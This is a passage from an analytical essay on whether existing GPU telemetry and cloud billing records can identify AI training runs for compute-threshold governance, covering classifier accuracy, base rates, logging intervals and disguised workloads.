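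Removing the level features still leaves some information about scale. The list of removed features covers means, percentiles, minimum, maximum and range, but not the standard deviation, which is 20 W on the small GPU and 100 W on the large one. Temperature isn't on the list either. If the second forest still receives the mean temperature, it has some information about the power level, mixed with the effects of cooling. The share of time a GPU is active is nearly the same as its average GPU utilization, so the second forest may still have that level too.

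The table shows what each counter can plausibly contribute under this design. The entries are inferences from how the counters work, because Rahman and Tajdari did not measure any of these contributions.

| Counter | Level: AI or non-AI | Shape: training or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used | Shows space for large weights and caches, or a software reservation | Growth while the job starts; usually flat afterwards |
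| Power | Separates idle and light work from heavy work | Swings from evaluation, checkpoints and gaps between requests |
| GPU utilization | Separates idle from active GPUs | Length and spacing of pauses |
| Memory utilization | Shows how often kernels access memory | Mostly the same pauses, sometimes a change between phases |
| Temperature | Repeats the power level, with errors from cooling | Slow drift |
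| SM and memory clocks | Show idle states and the GPU model | Changes at power limits; otherwise little |
| PCIe traffic | Shows how much data the host exchanges with the GPU | Input bursts and checkpoints, if a reading catches them |

*WorkloadTruth* uses fixed thresholds instead of a trained classifier, and counts memory growth of at least 5 MiB per reading as a sign of training. This signal is most useful near the start of a job, because memory use in PyTorch normally stops growing after the first few steps. In a five-minute recording, 2 of 19 windows include part of the first 30 seconds, but in a day-long job only 2 of about 5,760 would. If the classifier stores the start-up growth and counts it in every later window, the operator has to monitor each job from its beginning.

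Rahman and Tajdari argue that power is valuable for a more basic reason, which is that no one can update the weights without using the extra energy of the backward pass. But that extra energy is an amount per token, and NVML doesn't count tokens, so their argument doesn't establish a fixed power level that identifies training.

The power counter was also checked against a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. Across 13 ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 W for each additional watt on the counter. This supports using the counter to measure the level of power. It is weaker evidence that the counter captures the shape of the power trace, because individual readings were typically 38 W off the fitted line.

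### Do the levels really need to go?

Rahman and Tajdari don't report an accuracy for either of the two forests. The 98.2 percent apparently comes from a single forest with all 166 features, levels included, because they refer to a "166-feature space" when discussing that result. So that figure isn't evidence that shape alone can separate training from inference at one reading per second.

In their tests across GPU models, a classifier trained on data from one consumer GPU and tested on a data-center GPU often had an accuracy below 50 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. The levels are probably the cause, since they differ so much between these GPUs. But when they trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent for every model. If that classifier also used the levels, varied training data may solve the problem without removing them. The held-out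 GPU ran many of the same workloads as the others, though, so the test shows how well the classifier handles new hardware but not new workloads.

The results for shorter windows suggest that levels matter a great deal. Accuracy was 98.15 percent with five-second windows, 98.21 percent with 30-second windows, and between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for all lengths from 15 seconds to two minutes. A five-second window has only five readings of each counter, too few to calculate autocorrelation at 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and it misses most checkpoints, evaluation phases and gaps between requests. It provides only the average of each counter and a rough idea of how much the counter fluctuates from second to second.

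If slow rhythms were essential, accuracy should have improved much more as the windows grew. Most likely, the levels and this rough fluctuation are enough to tell training from inference for most runs in this dataset. But the memory-growth features may also describe the start of the run rather than the window, in which case they would supply information from outside the five seconds. Training the second forest on five-second windows, once with the levels and once without them, would settle the question.

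The shape of the power signal can be enough when an instrument reads power much faster, as the H200 probe study showed. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop study, had more mixed results. It used high-frequency power readings from one GPU and built a reference only from training runs of Llama language models, then measured how far other jobs were from that reference. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to it, and inference was farther away. But training the image network ResNet-50 was also far away, and the older language model BERT was near the boundary.

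The method therefore detects a particular kind of training. If a verifier set the boundary tightly around language-model training, the method would miss the training of image networks, but widening the boundary to include them might cause some inference to be classified as training. A random forest fitted to data from many kinds of training avoids this problem only for those kinds.

### Why one ratio can't identify training

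A separate experiment by Rahman and Tajdari on arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte, supports using changes over time. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 NVL, and in 101 of them (35 percent) the arithmetic intensity fell within the range for training.

| Type of work | Configurations | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Image-network inference (ResNet) | 95 | Enters the range as the batch grows |
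| Prompt processing (GPT-2) | 115 | Matches training almost exactly with 32-bit numbers |
| Text generation (GPT-2) | 30 | Stays limited by memory |
| Inference with other number formats | 18 | The format shifts the ratio, although the task stays the same |
| Forward passes of a training program | 9 | The nearest relative of training, without the backward pass and the weight update |
| Vision-transformer inference | 19 | Enters the range even with a single image |

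The overlap follows from the arithmetic of a layer. The layer from NVIDIA's guide, with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512, performs 315 operations per byte in the forward pass. The backward pass needs two more multiplications. Each involves the same number of operations and three tables of the same sizes as in the forward pass, one each for the inputs, weights and outputs, so each also performs 315 operations per byte.

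The optimizer update does lower the average for the whole training step. Each of the three multiplications takes 4.3 billion operations and moves 13.6 MB. Adam moves another 28 bytes for each of the 4.2 million weights, or 117 MB, and does very little arithmetic. The step as a whole performs

$$\frac{3 \times 4.3\times10^{9}}{3 \times 13.6\times10^{6} + 117\times10^{6}} \approx 81\ \text{operations per byte}$$

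The ratio of operations to bytes doesn't reveal whether the GPU is training, because the observer doesn't know the batch size. Inference on the same layer with a batch of about 90 also performs 81 operations per byte. An observer who knew the network and the batch size could use the difference between 81 and 315 to tell whether the GPU is training.

Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations as difficult cases, so the share of customers' inference jobs that look like training could be higher or lower than 35 percent. The sweep rules out arithmetic intensity as a sufficient test, though a ratio far outside the training range would still be useful evidence that a GPU isn't training. It doesn't prove that every static measure fails, and a classifier that adds memory, power and utilization levels may do better, as the five-second windows suggest.

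### PCIe traffic

PCIe traffic is the only one of the nine counters that measures data entering and leaving the GPU. It accounts for at least 27 of the 166 features: 13 for each direction and one for the total. In principle, it could help tell training from inference in several ways.

Input traffic depends on the number of examples. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic per example as inference, so an inference job that does the same total arithmetic on the same network receives about three times as much input. But input size varies far more between kinds of data. A batch of 256 color images of 224 × 224 pixels takes 154 MB as 32-bit numbers, while a batch of eight texts with 2,048 tokens each takes 0.13 MB at 8 bytes per token. High input traffic is therefore better evidence that a job processes images than that it runs inference.

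The counter can also miss transfers because it covers only 20 milliseconds of every second. Suppose a training job loads that batch of images twice a second over a link that carries 25 GB per second. Each transfer takes 6 milliseconds, so a reading overlaps one of the two transfers about 5 percent of the time. If the timing is effectively random, a 30-second window has one or two readings above zero on average, and about a fifth of all windows have none. The true average is 308 MB per second, but the classifier would get either zeros or a few very high values.

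Longer transfers are easier to detect. Copying the 14 GB of weights from a 7-billion-parameter model to the host for a checkpoint takes 0.56 seconds at the same speed, so a reading would coincide with it 58 percent of the time. The clearest case is training that keeps the optimizer state in host memory, as ZeRO-Offload does. For this model, the GPU then sends 14 GB of gradients to the host and receives 14 GB of new weights at every step. An inference server that keeps some of its weights in host memory also receives large amounts of data, but it has no gradients to send back. For these jobs, comparing traffic in the two directions could be more informative than either total.

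Nobody has published a test of whether PCIe traffic alone can tell training from inference. Some operators could run one with data they already store. For example, the ByteDance production GPU cluster described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* logs PCIe and NVLink traffic among its 54 monitoring fields.

### Evidence for combinations

The comparison of classifiers gives some indication of how the signals work together. All four received the same windows:

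| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.2% |
| XGBoost | 98.1% |
| Support vector machine | 96.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89.8% |

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. High power, for instance, always counts toward the same class by the same amount, whatever the memory or utilization. A forest can treat high power as a sign of training when utilization is steady and as a sign of something else when it isn't. The forest mislabels 1.8 percent of the windows, compared with 10.2 percent for logistic regression.

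Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the forest uses interactions between features, such as the variation of power together with the growth of memory. That is plausible, but the gap of 8 percentage points between the forest and logistic regression has another possible cause. Suppose training always draws between 200 and 300 W, while other jobs draw either less or more. A tree can isolate that range with two tests of power alone, but logistic regression can't do so with a single weight for power. The gap may therefore reflect both interactions between signals and nonlinear effects of individual signals.

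One additional classifier could separate these effects. The XGBoost trees in the comparison make up to six tests in a row. If each tree could make only one, the model could fit any curve to each feature and add the results, but it couldn't capture interactions between features. An accuracy near 98 percent would mean that combinations hardly matter, while one near 90 percent would support Rahman and Tajdari's explanation. The model would still use some combinations, because a few of the features, such as power divided by utilization, already combine two counters.

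### Signals outside the nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari partly attribute their results to sustained matrix-unit use, which they say helps separate AI from other work. None of the classifier's nine counters measures it, but the classifier may have detected it indirectly, from unusually high power at a given utilization.

A direct reading, such as DCGM's, would probably help more with the first decision than with the second. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, a guide to GPU monitoring, puts jobs that keep the matrix units active at least 50 percent of the time and the SMs at least 60 percent into a single class, which includes both deep-learning training and large-scale inference.

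They also write that the classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic from GPUs exchanging weights and gradients during training. But NVLink traffic isn't among the nine counters either, and elsewhere they list it and matrix-unit activity as additional signals that a future monitor could use. Communication could still affect the counters they did log. Power may fall while GPUs wait for one another, and on machines without NVLink the exchange itself may pass over PCIe. The classifier would then be using power or PCIe traffic to identify training.

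A feature ranking might have cleared this up. Rahman and Tajdari write that they kept XGBoost to analyze feature importance, but the figure they refer to shows detection rates for disguised training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page for the paper, dated June 17, 2026, mentions no corrected version. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding page for a follow-up project, Rahman links to a code repository. The developers of *WorkloadTruth* state that neither the trained classifier nor the dataset was ever published.

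Anyone with the recordings could run an ablation in little computing time. It would take 19 classifiers for each of the two decisions: nine trained on a single counter, nine trained with one counter removed, and one trained on all nine counters. Removing power would mean dropping its 13 statistics, five autocorrelations, rhythm, ratio to utilization and correlation with memory, as well as the energy feature. A further test should remove power and temperature together, because the forest could otherwise infer much of the power level from temperature.

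## Whether the counters operators already log are enough for governance

If a cloud company could tell from its existing logs which customers train large networks, it could support AI regulation without new hardware and without reading anyone's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers this "likely feasible" for large-scale training and inference. The argument that today's logs are enough rests on five premises:

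1. Operators already keep the necessary readings.
2. The rules depend on properties that the readings reveal.
3. The classifier makes few enough errors.
4. The jobs in the tests resemble the jobs that regulators care about.
5. The readings are genuine, and nobody has disguised the job.

A regulator who wants proof needs all five to hold, but a cloud company that only has to decide which customers to question needs less.

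### What operators store

NVML returns a reading when a program requests one. To build a record, an operator has to run such a program, choose how often it polls and decide how long to keep the results. An operator with access to nine counters may therefore have no record of them, and some production systems store far less data than the classification experiments used.

*Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues) describes how Indiana University tracks its NVIDIA GPUs. Each GPU keeps one record per process in a buffer. On the P100 and V100, the buffer holds 4,000 records by default before new ones replace the oldest. When a job ends, a script copies its records into the database of Slurm, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The paper's sample record contains a process's start time, run time, GPU utilization, memory utilization and peak memory use. It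 has no power, temperature or clock readings, and it isn't a time series.

The university reduces these records to one utilization figure per job. For a job that reserves $N$ GPUs for $T$ seconds, the figure is

$$U = \frac{\sum_p U_p\,T_p}{N\,T}$$

where $U_p$ is the GPU utilization of process $p$ and $T_p$ is its run time. A job that holds a steady 50 percent for an hour gets the same figure as one that alternates between 0 and 100 percent every minute. Nobody can work out a rhythm or a coefficient of variation from such a record. The database field also has a limit of 65,535 characters. At the length of the sample record, that is room for about 400 records, while one reading per second would produce 3,600 in an hour.

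Weakley and colleagues also surveyed other computing centers. They estimate that the survey reached over 300 institutions, but only 11 replied. Eight tracked GPU utilization, mostly with their own scripts, and one used DCGM. Eleven replies are too few to show what is typical, and centers that monitor their GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Logging may have become more common since then, because Slurm added its own way of collecting GPU usage in February 2023.

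Other operators do store time series, but at very different intervals. Microsoft recorded each GPU's utilization, memory, temperature and power once a minute on the cluster described in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019). MIT recorded the GPUs in its cluster every 100 milliseconds, which it called "an unprecedented level of detail". The last column of the table shows how much data a classifier with 30-second windows would have.

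| Where the readings come from | Interval | Readings per counter in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MIT dataset | 0.1 seconds | 300 |
| Rahman and Tajdari's experiment | 1 second | 30 |
| Polaris supercomputer | 5 seconds | 6 |
| Perlmutter supercomputer | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Microsoft cluster, 2019 | 1 minute | 1 or none |
| Indiana University | One record per process | None |

The two main classification experiments used the two shortest intervals in the table. Slower logs might still work, since Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy hardly fell when they shortened the window from 30 seconds to 5. But the shorter window held five consecutive readings, which are not the same as six readings spread over 30 seconds. They could test slower logging by keeping only every fifth or tenth reading from their recordings and retraining the classifier.

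Much less is public about commercial clouds. *Governing Through the Cloud* draws on published privacy policies and six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. It concludes that providers already collect billing records, which show what hardware a customer had and for how long, as well as cluster-level power consumption and network traffic. It says only that some providers collect readings from individual accelerators, which include most of the nine counters. Providers keep records for as long as the law or their business requires. They could keep one-second GPU readings for days or for years, and a large training run can last for months.

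The cost of storage is a weak reason for not keeping them. Nine counters, at four bytes each and one reading per second, take

$$9 \times 4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1\ \text{MB}$$

per GPU per day. For 100,000 GPUs over 90 days, that is 28 TB before compression, which is little for a company that owns 100,000 GPUs. The premise is true of billing records, then, and only sometimes true of GPU time series, but a provider that wanted to make it true could probably do so cheaply.

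### What the rules count

Most of the classification research is about identifying what kind of job is running, whereas the rules mostly depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use $10^{26}$, the figure from the former Executive Order 14110. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check.

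Suppose a GPU sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. To reach $10^{26}$ operations, a developer then needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 6.9\times10^{7}\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

That is 69 million GPU-hours, or about 32,000 GPUs for 90 days. The EU's threshold takes a tenth of that.

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives a different estimate for the same threshold: about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. That comes to 130 million GPU-hours, nearly twice as many, and implies $2.1\times10^{14}$ operations per second for each GPU. The difference between 34 and 40 percent explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from the assumed peak speed, which must be about $6.3\times10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly two-thirds of the 16-bit peak of the fastest H100. Two calculations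 that look reasonable can therefore differ by a factor of two because of their assumptions alone.

GPU utilization doesn't settle the matter, since it can read 100 percent at almost any true speed. The table applies three speeds to the same 69 million GPU-hours:

| True speed per GPU | Share of an H100's 16-bit peak | Total operations | GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{14}$ per second | 10% | $2.5\times10^{25}$ | 100% |
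| $4\times10^{14}$ per second | 40% | $1.0\times10^{26}$ | 100% |
| $6\times10^{14}$ per second | 60% | $1.5\times10^{26}$ | 100% |

The counter reads the same for the first job, which stays far below the American thresholds, as for the last, which is well above them. Power would differ somewhat, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could calibrate it for a particular device. Activity counters would narrow the range further, but they aren't among the nine.

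GPU-hours give a reliable upper limit. A customer who used 10 million GPU-hours on H100s can't have performed more than about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. Either limit rules out $10^{26}$ operations, but not $10^{25}$. If GPU utilization averaged 60 percent, the GPUs were idle 40 percent of the time, and the limit falls by 40 percent.

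Correcting for utilization lowers the limit least for the jobs that matter most. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organization uses to develop language models. Jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median GPU utilization of 98.4 percent, so the correction would lower the limit by less than 2 percent for a typical job of that size. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that GPU utilization on two such clusters was mostly either 0 or 100 percent.

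A model's total training compute can also come from several jobs. A developer may restart a run many times, train in several data centers or continue training months later. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer toward the total. GPU counters don't show which jobs contributed to the same model, so someone has to link the jobs using customer records or the developer's report.

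Some rules depend on facts that telemetry can't show or isn't needed to check. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but no counter shows what kind of data a model is trained on. The order also required companies to report clusters that had fast connections between machines and could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. A list of the hardware is enough to check whether a cluster meets those criteria.

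### How often a flag would be right

For the training-or-not question, Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier finds 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the others. These rates look good, but they don't tell an operator how many flags are correct, because that also depends on how common training is. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of training windows that the classifier finds and $f$ the share of other windows that it flags, the share of correct flags is

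$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

If 200 of 10,000 telemetry windows (2 percent) come from training, the classifier flags 198 of them, along with 300 of the other 9,800. About 40 percent of its 498 flags are therefore correct.

| Share of windows that are training | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 97% |

The rates may also change, since a commercial cloud's inference servers could produce more or fewer false flags than the test data did. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in production if a false positive triggers a report to a regulator.

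The base rate depends on whether the operator counts jobs or GPU time. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3 percent of jobs but 73.3 percent of GPU time, and most of those on 17 to 64 machines continued the training of existing language models. Suppose, for simplicity, that the jobs on 17 or more machines are the only training jobs. With the same classifier, 52 percent of flags are correct if the operator tests one window from every job, and 99 percent are correct if it draws windows at random from all GPU time. The lower figure is more relevant because an investigator has to deal with jobs and customers.

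An operator can also demand stronger evidence before raising a flag, because the classifier outputs a probability of training. A higher cutoff produces fewer false flags but misses more training. The probability needs adjusting first, however, because it reflects the mix of jobs behind it. Suppose the classifier gives a window a 90 percent probability, and that this is correct for data in which half of the windows are training. The odds are 9 to 1. Where only 2 percent of windows are training, the odds are

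$$9 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18$$

and the probability is about 16 percent. An operator who took the 90 percent at face value would be wrong about most such windows.

#### Several windows from one job

Most jobs last much longer than 30 seconds, so an operator can check many windows before deciding. Suppose the operator flags a job only if at least two of three windows look like training. If each error were independent of the others, the false-positive rate would fall to

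$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3 \approx 0.28\%$$

With a base rate of 2 percent, 88 percent of flags would then be correct. With more windows, the figure would approach 100 percent.

But errors within one job are not independent. An inference server that resembles training at noon probably still resembles it at one o'clock, because it runs the same network with the same settings. Suppose the classifier always mistakes the same 2 percent of non-training jobs for training, and its other errors are random. Combining many windows removes the random errors but leaves the 2 percent. If 200 of 10,000 jobs are training, the operator gets 196 false flags and 200 correct ones, so only about half of the flags are right, however long the operator watches. Readings from more GPUs don't solve this either, because the classifier will mostly make the same mistake on every GPU that serves the same model.

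In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) avoid part of the problem by setting the false-alarm rate for a whole run. They simulated a data center's power draw and looked for the repeating cycle of training steps. In five-minute windows, their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For a day of observation, they set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent per run. If the method still found 96 percent of training runs, about 95 percent of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 2 percent.

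Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to existing logs. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference without a steady rhythm, so a real inference server with a regular cycle could set off a false alarm every day. They acknowledge that the method detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. The method also needs at least two power readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Neither a log with one reading per second nor the one-second power average on newer NVIDIA GPUs meets that requirement.

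#### Billing records as a filter

Filtering jobs by billing records before classification can raise the base rate of training. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 jobs are training. Only 20 jobs use enough GPU-hours to come near a legal threshold, and 15 of these are training. If the operator classifies only those 20, it should expect 14.8 correct flags and 0.15 false ones, so 99 percent of the flags are correct.

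This is a large improvement over 40 percent, but little of it comes from the classifier. An operator who questioned all 20 customers would already be right about 15 of them. The classifier only lets the operator avoid questioning most of the other five. If one of those five is a large inference service that the classifier consistently gets wrong, the operator would still question that customer.

*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends this order. Very few customers have access to enough hardware for a frontier model, so a provider can ignore the vast majority of jobs. According to the paper, billing data is also very hard or impossible for a customer to alter, whereas customers can change what the GPU readings look like.

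### Whether the test jobs resemble frontier training

The published accuracies come from small jobs. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that researchers mostly produced the labeled data by running the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and datasets than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations and scales. This warning also applies to Rahman and Tajdari's later experiment, which tested nine GPU models but used no machine with more than eight GPUs. A run of $10^{26}$ operations might use 32,000 GPUs.

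Large jobs also behave differently from the jobs on most research clusters. According to Cornelius and colleagues, about 75 percent of jobs on Polaris use their GPUs for half of their run time or less. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 machines spent only 1.1 percent of their time at low utilization. A classifier that recognizes networks or activities by their pauses will have few pauses to use in such a job.

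Large jobs may have clearer signs. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that frontier training will use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant speed, exchange data between machines in regular patterns and have little contact with the Internet. Billing records contain the number of accelerators, and the provider's network equipment can measure the traffic. The nine counters give only a rough idea of whether the speed is constant, and a busy inference service may be just as steady. Network records might help more with the largest jobs than anything NVML reports, but this is still a prediction.

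A provider can reduce the mismatch by collecting its own examples. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers run or simulate labeled jobs on each hardware configuration large enough for frontier training, and that providers with similar hardware pool their data. Any one company may have few such configurations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses an external probe instead of the built-in counters, adds a customer's declared work to the classifier's examples of non-training. It also tests a monitor built without any examples of training. Both approaches require the provider to have recordings of the declared work first, because a classifier offers no guarantee for declared work that was missing from its data.

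Such datasets become outdated, and this can happen quickly. In the Summit results, a power classifier lost much of its accuracy within three months on an ordinary mix of jobs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists reliable classification as an unsolved problem partly because AI hardware, software and algorithms keep changing. It also lists protecting customers' privacy and dealing with customers who try to mislead the classifier as open problems.

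*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, is more optimistic. It rates workload classification as "currently deployable" where customers cooperate, which means that prototypes or working systems must exist. Its evidence for the rating is weak, though. It cites the 95 percent accuracy on the MIT data as accuracy in identifying AI training, but those data contain no labeled jobs of any other kind. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, which appeared two months later, supports the rating better because it includes inference and non-AI work.

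Classification will also become harder if training and inference converge, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns they may. The paper notes that the governance literature has not yet produced a comprehensive framework for computation used at inference time. Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference within a single job. If the GPUs in a run spend 80 percent of their time generating text and 20 percent updating the weights from it, a classifier that labels 30-second windows might correctly call 80 percent of them inference. An operator who counted only the "training" windows would then miss most of the computation behind the finished model. Better telemetry can't settle whether the text generation should count toward a threshold, because that is a legal question.

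### Who supplies the readings

All of these accuracy figures depend on the data being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari state that their result holds only if the counters are trustworthy, and Gargiulo and Kulp caution that readings from the chip itself may not be genuine. Disguised workloads are a separate problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguised workloads of a kind it hadn't seen before.

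A cloud company that reads the counters on its own machines doesn't have to rely on the customer for them, but a regulator who gets the readings from the owner of the GPUs has to rely on that owner. For frontier AI, the owner is often the developer or its close partner. *Governing Through the Cloud* observes that many leading AI companies build their own data centers or have financial ties to the company that hosts them, and that both sides then profit from fast progress. It recommends more outside scrutiny in these cases. The premise that existing counters are enough for governance is therefore most plausible for a small customer on a large cloud, and least plausible for the companies whose models the thresholds are meant to cover.

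### Screening, reporting and proof

For screening, existing records are probably enough, provided that the operator starts with the billing data. *Governing Through the Cloud* outlines a suitable procedure. The provider identifies the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model, verifies the identity of anyone who rents one, asks what they intend to run, and compares the answer with an automated classification. If the two disagree or the classifier is unsure, a person follows up. Because a false flag leads only to a conversation, an operator can tolerate half of its flags being wrong. The GPU counters help with the comparison, but a provider that stores only utilization averages could still carry out the other steps.

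Developers have to report a number of operations, and existing records can expose only large errors in that number. Suppose a developer's jobs used 69 million GPU-hours on H100s at nearly 100 percent utilization, and the developer reports $2\times10^{25}$ operations. The GPUs would have averaged $8\times10^{13}$ operations per second, or 8 percent of their 16-bit peak, and a regulator could reasonably ask why such an expensive run was so slow. But if the developer reports $8\times10^{25}$ and the true figure is $1.1\times10^{26}$, the implied speeds are 32 and 44 percent of the peak. Both are plausible for a large training run, so the coarse counters can't show which figure is right, even though only the true one exceeds the American thresholds. Activity counters, or a power calibration for the particular job, might narrow the range enough to decide some of these cases.

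The coarse counters are not enough to prove compliance. A developer that claims to have trained nothing above a threshold would have to show that the readings are genuine, that they cover all of its GPUs and that none of them come from a training job that looks like something else. An accuracy of 98.2 percent on small jobs doesn't establish any of this. Tamper-resistant metering of operations on the chip might help establish it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it still needs research. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough data centers to use the new chips. Inspectors could already count the GPUs at a site, but they can't watch what the GPUs do between visits.
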